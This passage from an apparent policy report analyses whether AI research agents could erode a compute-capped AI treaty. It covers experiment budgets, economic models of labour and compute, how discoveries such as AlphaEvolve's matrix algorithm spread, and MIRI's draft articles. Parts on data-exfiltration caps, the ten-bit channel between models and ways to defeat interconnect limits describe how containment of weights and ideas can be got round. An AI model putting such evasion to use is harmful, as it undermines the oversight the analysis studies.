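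The largest gains came from changing the task. In the puzzle project, the agents with perfect scores stopped using reinforcement learning. They generated many puzzles, had a program work out the best move at every step, and trained the model to copy those moves. This solution is sensible and the rules allowed it, but it only works where a program can already compute the right answer, so it wouldn't help train a model on problems nobody can solve yet. Without the puzzle project, Opus 5's average would fall from 0.250 to about 0.205. In the pruning project, the original code removes weights from a finished model in a single pass. The best solution also retrained the model afterwards, so part of its gain came from using more computation.

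Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for instance through a new objective or update rule. These scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. But stronger models made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of the changes themselves.

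*MLS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning and likewise found them noticeably better at tuning than at producing new methods that hold up in controlled tests. Chi and colleagues cite a similar result for autoresearch, where the agent's edits amounted to tuning and did worse than two standard tuning programs.

With more reasoning, the agents attempted more ambitious changes. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. In OpenAI's agent software, the only one that offers the lowest setting, the typical cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. The extra cost was all for inference, since every agent had the same four hours on one GPU. A facility with a strict limit on experiments could therefore still get better results by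 letting its agents reason for longer.

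## How much experiment computing past discoveries needed

If agents could keep improving their results from a fixed amount of experimentation by reasoning for longer, capping experiments would do little to slow research as long as inference stayed plentiful. The methods behind today's models give some evidence about how much experimentation research needs, because the researchers who introduced them usually reported the experiments they ran.

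### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett compiled his 2025 catalogue of algorithmic innovations from the reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best open models when they came out. He listed the pre-training methods that the developers had adopted, whether or not other researchers cited them often. The 36 innovations range from the transformer to a way of removing duplicate lines from training text.

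He then estimated two quantities from the paper that introduced each method. The first, total operations, is the number of FLOP used in all the paper's experiments, including tests that remove one component to see whether it matters. The second, hardware capacity, is the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips. For the 2017 transformer paper, he estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, run on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, whose combined peak speed is less than a tenth of one H100's. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could repeat all those experiments in about 28 hours.

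Barnett also asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under various caps on computing. The table combines his results for caps based on GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and 8 H100s with counts, taken from his list, for the limits in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Cap | Innovations that fit under it |
|---|---|
| Total operations: GPT-2's training compute | About half |
| Total operations: 10²² FLOP | 24 of 36 |
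| Total operations: 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 of 36 |
| Hardware: 8 H100s | About half |
| Hardware: 16 H100s | 15 or 16 of the 23 with a known figure |

The treaty's FLOP limits apply to single training runs, while these counts add up all the experiments in a paper, so even more of the work would have been within the limits than the counts suggest. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

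The hardware rows probably overstate what a small group could have done, because 13 innovations have no hardware figure and ten of those are among the 12 that used more than 10²² FLOP. However, the seven innovations whose authors clearly had more than 16 H100s' worth of hardware are all ways of splitting a model or a long text across many chips. A group with 16 chips would have little use for most of them.

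Computing requirements have also grown. Among innovations that needed more than negligible FLOP, total operations rose by about 2.5× a year and the capacity of the hardware used rose by about 2.1×. The computing power that a dollar buys rose by only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels could slow progress.

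But the growth may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. In Barnett's data, groups with more hardware used more FLOP per paper. Few of these researchers had a strong reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

His figures also leave out a lot of work. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and the estimates exclude closed models, post-training and the earlier research that each innovation built on. They also exclude most later tests at larger scale, which can use more compute than the original research. For example, the original experiments on fill-in-the-middle, a method in the catalogue that trains a model to complete a gap in a text, used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation used 8.6 × 10²².

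The catalogue counts every innovation equally, which is a more serious problem for the conclusion about caps. Half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the progress or for very little of it.

### Gains that small experiments can miss

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain to a single innovation, the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. To measure that growth, the team trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

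prediction error = 1.9 + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, and A and α are constants for each design. A higher α means extra compute reduces the error faster. The fitted α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the older LSTM.

Because of this small difference, the transformer needs less compute than an LSTM to reach the same error, and its advantage grows with scale. If the LSTM uses compute C, the advantage is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it grows about 1.9-fold with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, it is about 77-fold.

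The study's other scale-dependent gain, estimated at 3.7-fold for a typical notable model of 2023, came from a better balance between model size and training data. Together with the switch to transformers, it accounts for 88% of the overall estimated gain on a logarithmic scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. Under their rule, a tenfold increase in compute means a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each.

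An autoresearch agent judges every change by a five-minute run, so it would undervalue or even reject changes like these. According to the study, limits on compute therefore make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use.

An agent could look for scale-dependent gains by comparing how quickly each design improves with scale, instead of comparing single scores. The study did this with models of at most 29 million weights, and its final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, which together are about as fast as one H100. So a group far below the 16-chip limit can find evidence that one design scales better than another.

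That evidence becomes unreliable when extrapolated far. The study estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. OpenAI's 2020 recommendation also came from extrapolation, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models used. Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla study, which corrected the error, used about 10²³ FLOP.

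The transformer shows that people can invent a scale-dependent method with little compute. Its inventors needed only the equivalent of about a day of H100 time, because the design was already clearly better at the scale they could run. They couldn't measure how much better it would be in models thousands of times larger.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only up to the amount of training compute available:

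capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is algorithm quality. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries add nothing until someone trains with more compute. If AI research worked like this, a training cap would eventually make the agents' discoveries worthless. But agents under a cap could still look for methods that suit small runs.

### More labour with the same experiment compute

Economists describe this problem with two inputs, research labour L and experiment compute K. Labour includes people and AI agents, so plentiful inference raises L. With equal weights, the combined research effort is

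F = (½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, clever planning can make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, it can do so only up to a point, and at σ = 0 each unit of labour needs a fixed amount of experiments.

Suppose L and K both start at 1, and agents then raise L to 10 while K stays at 1. For σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so

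F = (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1)^(−1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

For σ = 2, the exponent is ½, so

F = (½ × √10 + ½ × 1)² ≈ 2.08² ≈ 4.3

The difference grows quickly with more labour:

| Labour, with K fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. With σ = 0.5, adding agents can at most double research effort, while with σ = 2, adding agents can increase it without limit.

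An agreement might also reduce experiment compute, K. If K fell to a tenth while L rose tenfold, research effort would fall to a fifth of its original level at σ = 0.5 but triple at σ = 2. Whether a cap on experiments can offset a large supply of agents therefore depends heavily on σ.

Research effort isn't the same as progress. In the version by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, algorithms improve at the rate

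θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of existing algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated work, which Tadepalli calls "stepping on toes". If λ were 0.5, raising effort 4.3-fold would make progress only about 2.1 times as fast. The exponent φ determines whether earlier discoveries make the next proportional gain easier (φ above 1) or harder (φ below 1).

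Better algorithms also let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, which raises L again. If AI can fully replace human researchers, σ is above 1, and φ + λ exceeds 1, this loop can lead to explosive progress with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the limit on experiments constrains the loop, and explosive progress requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then also have produced explosive progress.

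### Two estimates of σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. When researchers' wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that can't will hardly change the ratio. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

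Their baseline model measures experiment compute in FLOP and gives σ = 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would come with about 28% more compute per employee. In the model above, multiplying labour by ten while holding K fixed would raise research effort about 4.6-fold.

The frontier-experiments model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. It gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the model rules out negative values). With σ = 0, extra labour alone would add nothing.

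The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If the price of a FLOP halves but the largest training run becomes ten times as big, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over these years. In the baseline model, they bought more compute as it got cheaper, so they seem to have been substituting it for labour. In the frontier-experiments model, their spending share grew even though experiments were getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't use labour instead.

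The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

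The baseline result isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their checks' results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters for explosive growth. A value just below 1 would still allow large gains from adding labour. With equal weights, tenfold labour would raise effort about 2.9-fold, and the ceiling would be around 300-fold.

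A training cap would also change the frontier-experiments model in ways the historical data can't show. Experiments came to need more computing because the largest models kept growing. If an agreement stopped that growth, the same chips could keep running a constant number of experiments at the largest permitted size. Agents might also learn to predict large results from smaller experiments more accurately than people do. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-size test. So even if σ is close to zero for frontier experiments, a limit on chips alone might not stop research aimed at models below the cap.

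### Whether progress can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, treats Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. Two of the co-authors are Whitfill and Wu themselves. The paper tries to avoid the problem by measuring the whole feedback loop, without first working out how labour and compute combine. Progress accelerates without additional people or chips if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

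(growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research effort) × (rise in research effort per capability point) × (capability points gained from better algorithms)

Capability points are points on Epoch AI's index. The first factor is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). One capability point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

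The paper's rough estimate is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A rate of 15% per point would imply a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true rate may be below 9%.

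However, the conclusion depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow. Putting 9% into the formula gives a product of about 0.56. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the first factor rises to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The response to better models has probably also risen recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

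When the product is below 1, algorithms keep improving even after the supply of people and chips stops growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. Over a long agreement, those gains could still add up to a large fall in the compute needed for a dangerous model.

The appendix also reports a more direct test of whether extra inference helps. In July 2026, Cunningham and other METR researchers had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT and compared the cost with that of human work. From interviews with contributors, they estimated that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agent's first improvements cost less, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars on inference and GPUs. This suggests that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then gain little from further search. However, the agent's results come from a single run, and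 a better model might find improvements that this one missed.

The paper also predicts that agents will make their biggest gains where checking results takes little compute. Progress could therefore be fast at first, then slow once the other parts of training account for most of the compute. This pattern would probably be stronger at a facility with plenty of inference and few experiments.

### Experiment budgets on 16 chips

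Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, or 2 × 10²³ a year. The table shows how long they would need for some of the work described so far. Multi-token prediction, the last method in the table, trains a model to predict several words at once.

| Work | Total FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One night of autoresearch | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Half an hour |
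| Experiments in the transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 hours |
| Experiments in the FlashAttention paper | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 27 hours |
| One agent's allowance in InnovationEval | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 7.8 days |
| Chinchilla study | 1.05 × 10²³ | 190 days |
| Experiments in the multi-token prediction paper | 3.85 × 10²³ | 1.9 years |

The 3,000 GPU-hours in the InnovationEval row are assumed to be H100 hours. They would take 187.5 hours on 16 H100s, or just under eight days. If the GPUs were actually 2.5 times as fast as H100s, the same 3,000 hours would equal about 20 days on 16 H100s.

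Of Barnett's 36 innovations, only multi-token prediction used more FLOP than 16 H100s could supply in a year. Limiting hardware but not time therefore delays most experiments of this kind without preventing them. The delay would still hinder research, because a researcher who waits six months for a result can't use it to choose experiments in the meantime.

An agent with enough compute to make a discovery may still be unlikely to make it. On the H100 assumption, 23 of the 36 innovations used less compute than each agent had in InnovationEval, yet neither agent came close to matching SDPO. The catalogue contains only ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many comparable projects failed. Sixteen H100s could run about 47 projects of InnovationEval's size in a year. If each project had a 2% chance of producing a valuable method, they would produce about one a year on average, but at 0.1% they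 would produce about one every two decades.

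## How a discovered algorithm spreads beyond the facility

Even one valuable method a year could weaken a limit on training if it reached developers outside the facility. Inspectors can count the chips in a monitored facility, and operators have a workable way to stop anyone from copying a model's weights out. A discovered method is much harder to contain because it is only a small amount of text.

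### Limits on outgoing data

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. One way to protect it is to cap how much data can leave the data centre. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB gets out, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB of anything. That is a hundredth of this model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for operators to set the cap according to the model's size and enforce it in hardware, so that it works even if nobody notices the attack.

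With a cap of 1 GB a day, for example, the times would be:

| What leaves | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| Weights of a 30-billion-weight model | 30 GB | 30 days |
| A 48-step method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, written out | About 5 kB | 0.4 seconds |
| An idea in one sentence | About 150 bytes | 0.01 seconds |

The size of the matrix method assumes 363 arithmetic operations (48 multiplications and 315 others) at about 15 characters each.

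No practical cap can stop the last two, because a facility that runs models for users has to send out their answers. Operators could tighten the cap by compressing those answers. Rinberg and colleagues shrank model-written text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, and to about 3% by first asking the model for a shorter version. Weights are harder to compress, so a tighter cap hinders people stealing weights more than it hinders users. But anyone smuggling out an idea can use the same compression, as the paper acknowledges.

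Rinberg and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which a larger Claude model sent only ten bits to a small one. The small model attempted a problem, asked the larger model ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and revised its answer. Of the problems that only stronger models had solved, the small model then solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Most of this improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On one test of school mathematics, it corrected 19% of its failures when it answered its own questions and 23% when the larger model answered them.

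Ten bits can convey a research result, though they convey little general ability. If a laboratory has 1,024 candidate training recipes, ten bits are enough to identify the one that worked best, which could save the laboratory from running most of the 1,024 experiments.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests saving bandwidth by having a strong model inside the protected area write "high-level experiment plans" and sending them to weaker models elsewhere in the operator's secure network to carry out. This makes sense if the aim is to protect weights. An agreement that tried to contain research would also need to control those plans and what the staff remember when they go home.

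### What others did with the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's release in May 2025 is a good test of how fast a discovery spreads. Novikov and colleagues published the method for multiplying 4×4 matrices in full. They described the search system but kept its code closed. The announcement gave only percentages for the faster Gemini kernel.

Mathematicians soon confirmed the 48-multiplication result, but AlphaEvolve was probably not the first to improve on Strassen's 49 for complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) credit Igor Kaporin with a similar result from November 2024 in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is different from Kaporin's, however. Dumas and his co-authors removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's version, but Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex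 to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of coordinates can remove them from Kaporin's.

They did so in June 2025, a month after the release, using the identity

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

where A and B are the matrices to multiply and U, V and W are any invertible matrices. Changing coordinates in this way turns one multiplication algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and his co-authors used the algorithm's symmetries to find U, V and W for which all the imaginary numbers disappear. The new version works with ordinary real numbers, which neural networks use, and the paper's PDF contains a program that checks it. Moran and colleagues later replaced the guesswork with a general procedure that either finds such a version or proves that none exists.

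The next problem was the number of additions. For large matrices with n rows and columns, the total number of operations is roughly

c × n^ω

Multiplying two n×n matrices recursively takes about cn^ω operations. The exponent ω is about 2.792 for the method that multiplies 4x4 matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. The constant c depends mainly on the number of additions. In the first efficient 48-multiplication program without complex numbers, which used 315 other operations, c was 10.84. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced rounding errors and lowered c to 9.88. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues cut the other operations to 204 and c to 7.38 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*.

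The standard improved form of Strassen's method has c = 6. By this formula alone, the version with c = 10.84 would overtake it only for matrices with more than 10¹⁷ rows, far too large to multiply in practice. The October 2026 version would overtake it at about a million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices to a more convenient form, the constants fall to 5.67 for the October 2026 version and 5 for Strassen's method, and the crossover is at around 4,500 rows, a size that large language models use. But the formula ignores conversion costs and the time spent moving data. Moran and colleagues note that fast algorithms are often slower in practice, and AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method. The result has spread and been improved, but it has had no known effect on AI training so far.

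### How open systems rebuilt the search

The white paper's description was enough for others to build similar systems. In September 2025, four months after the announcement, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) presented *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system from Sakana AI. It uses the search-and-replace edits and comment markers that Google DeepMind had described. It also adds features, such as rejecting near-duplicates of earlier candidates before using compute to test them.

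Many of these systems try the same problem from the AlphaEvolve paper, placing 26 circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the sequence of records:

| Source | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Best known in 2012 | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve, September 2025 | 2.63598 |

ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result in fewer than 150 program evaluations, but by only 0.00012. AlphaEvolve allows no overlap between circles, while ShinkaEvolve's main test allows a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ and OpenEvolve allows 10⁻⁶. Shrinking all 26 radii by 10⁻⁶ would reduce their sum by 0.000026, about a fifth of the margin, so the lead is probably real.

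*CodeEvolve* gives the best public figures for cost. Its developers work at the Brazilian financial company Inter&Co and two universities. They ran it once with Google's Gemini 2.5 models and once with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model small enough for a single H100. On the problem of packing 26 circles, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 model calls costing $6 with Qwen, and after about 400 calls costing $35 with Gemini.

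CodeEvolve's score of 5 out of 9 against AlphaEvolve uses the better of its two versions on each benchmark. The Qwen version alone matched or beat AlphaEvolve on only three. CodeEvolve did clearly worse on two inequality problems, and none of the nine benchmarks involved matrix multiplication or kernels. AlphaEvolve's scores came from its published results because nobody outside Google could run both systems under the same conditions.

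These systems also had the advantage of knowing what AlphaEvolve had achieved. The prompt in *Helix* (2026) gives the model AlphaEvolve's score of 2.635 and several hints about the geometry. In a log in *EvoDuet* (2026), an agent searches the web for ThetaEvolve's circle-packing program by file name, including the starting positions and the procedure for shrinking the radii. Research agents can find published code and build on it themselves, so matching a record with this help is good evidence of how discoveries will spread, though weak evidence that the systems could have set the record on their own.

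Some discoveries also work with models other than the one that helped find them. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a procedure in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, solves competition problems by writing and reviewing several answers. The procedure also helped three other OpenAI models. Another search produced a new rule for balancing the load between experts while a mixture-of-experts model trains, so ShinkaEvolve already applies to training recipes.

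### Why a discovery may stay inside

Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's results, but a laboratory or a government could keep such results secret. The scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year before the announcement, and leading laboratories keep most of their training methods unpublished. These secrets are small enough to leak in a conversation, but a competitor who learns one may gain little, because the recipe for a leading model contains many choices that depend on one another and on the data.

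Some know-how is also hard to write down. The models that had memorised details of SDPO still couldn't reproduce its results. Even working code may not be enough to reproduce a result. When CodeEvolve's developers ran ShinkaEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B, its best circle packing scored 2.616, well below AlphaEvolve's result and ShinkaEvolve's previous record. Lange and colleagues, who developed ShinkaEvolve, had used stronger models and knew the system better.

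A kernel tuned for one chip is often slower on another, so it is less valuable to a developer with different chips. But a new search takes so few resources that this developer may only need to hear that a large gain exists to find a kernel that works for them.

The strongest protection is probably the amount of compute needed to use a discovered method. A method that halves the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is worth a lot to a company with 100,000 chips, but a group with sixteen H100s would still need about 250 years to finish the reduced run. Such a method can circulate without immediate harm as long as the agreement keeps large clusters under control. However, a state that later left the agreement with its chips could use everything discovered in the meantime.

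Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which indirectly indicates how much secrecy achieves. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in four months. On that assumption, the closed laboratories' combined advantages, including their secrets and larger budgets, amount to only about a doubling of effective compute.

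The short lag doesn't prove that secrets leak. Open developers can use distillation, which passes on a closed model's abilities without revealing the methods behind them. They may also discover the same methods independently, read about them in papers, or hire researchers who already know them. The lag may be longer than it looks, because some open models are tuned to do well on benchmarks and closed laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them. The estimate suggests that secrecy has not kept competitors far behind, but it can't show how any particular method spread.

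### Born secret: the nuclear precedent

The closest legal precedent for containing knowledge is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It restricted all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government released the data. The rule applied even to people who had never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Such information is called "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it. Congress kept this rule when it rewrote the act in 1954 to let private companies into nuclear power.

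The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows that a democracy can place a whole field of knowledge under secrecy by law, but it did not stop other capable states for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies. The act also cut Britain off from American nuclear research, though British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war. The scientists took home what they remembered, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

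The best-known challenge came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified material and interviews. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner.

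Meanwhile a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, described the design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret principle is constitutional. The government had delayed one publisher for six months but could not stop other people from working out the idea from public sources.

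Secrecy would be harder to maintain in AI research than it was in nuclear weapons research. Much of nuclear weapons science began inside a secret wartime project, while most of the methods behind today's models are already public. It would also be harder to decide what to keep secret, since the same kernel can speed up both a customer-service chatbot and a forbidden training run. Testing Morland's description of the hydrogen bomb required a national weapons programme, whereas anyone with a GPU can test a small change to a training recipe in five minutes.

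Research agents make independent rediscovery cheaper too. Hansen had spent years collecting documents, whereas CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's circle-packing score for $6. A born-secret rule for AI would also restrict an agent's output as soon as the agent produced it. A company running 30,000 agents would need to recognise the restricted ideas among everything else the agents wrote. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly ban sharing certain research.

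In both fields, though, knowledge has limited use without scarce equipment. Many physicists understand the principle of an atomic bomb, but few countries have one, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to make. Large clusters of AI chips play a similar role under an agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the amount of fissile material a bomb needs has a physical minimum, while each better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed to train a given model.

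## MIRI's draft treaty: permitted inference and banned research

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would control both large computing clusters and research ideas, though clusters are easier to find. Scher and three colleagues wrote it to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

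### What the draft forbids

Article IV sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The 10²⁴ limit is slightly below the training compute of the best open models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models have a lower limit because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of these. An agreement can't recall those weights, but it can limit how much anyone retrains them.

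Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be limited to methods on an approved list, which would start with the major methods already known. Inspectors who found an unlisted method in the code would have evidence of forbidden research. Runs below 10²² FLOP would face no such check. An experiment the size of the one in the SDPO paper uses about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/300 of that threshold.

Article V gives states 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

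Under Article VII, inspectors check what the chips in these facilities are doing. One proposed safeguard is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups process different parts of the text and exchange their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, each exchange is about 2 TB and takes more than four hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and a run needs many thousands of steps. An answer to a user is only a few kilobytes, so the same connection hardly affects inference. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) warns that better methods of distributed training might defeat this safeguard. Slower connections also wouldn't hinder research agents, which exchange only text and code.

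Article VIII restricts research on better or more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

Much of what research agents produce is neither clearly permitted nor clearly banned. Article VIII covers training methods that would significantly increase capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". AlphaEvolve's tiling rule does neither, although many small savings like it could add up to a large one. It is also unclear whether the ban covers rules for using a finished model, like the AutoTTS controller. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that leaves the weights unchanged, but its notes on Article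 VIII extend the ban to better algorithms for inference. In a post on secret projects that same month, MIRI admitted that it didn't yet have a good working definition of restricted research.

### Why limits on chips aren't enough

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it anyway. One is that steady progress shrinks the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch. If methods become three times as efficient each year, that cluster becomes a third as large each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

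Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A jump might come with little warning, leaving the authorities less time to lower the limits than steady progress would. MIRI also worries that an approach other than today's neural networks might need so little hardware that tracking AI chips would not reveal it.

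Research agents have so far contributed mostly to steady progress. They are good at tuning and speeding up existing code, but neither agent in InnovationEval invented a training method close to SDPO. Better agents might also produce jumps, and the compute needed to test an idea would then matter more. MIRI concludes from Barnett's catalogue of past innovations that chip controls alone would have prevented only about a third of them.

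### How fast the 16-chip limit would erode

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed compared with 16-bit numbers, and that they run at half their peak:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

That is about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, so 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years. With 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years.

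If methods become g times as efficient, the cluster can match the same model in 730/g days:

| Improvement in methods | g | Days on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 730 |
| A single 1% gain | 1.01 | 723 |
| Two years at a third of the historical rate | 2.1 | 351 |
| One jump the size of the transformer | 7.2 | 101 |
| Two years at threefold a year | 9 | 81 |
| Two years at tenfold a year | 100 | 7 |

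A 1% gain shortens the two-year run by about a week, and about 220 such gains, compounded, would shorten it to 81 days. A 10²⁴ FLOP run is impractical on so few chips because it takes too long, so faster kernels count too.

To restore the two-year barrier after two years of threefold annual progress, the authorities would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to fewer than two. They probably couldn't enforce that limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) already calls clusters of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable". A research ban that works is therefore more useful than repeated cuts to the limit.

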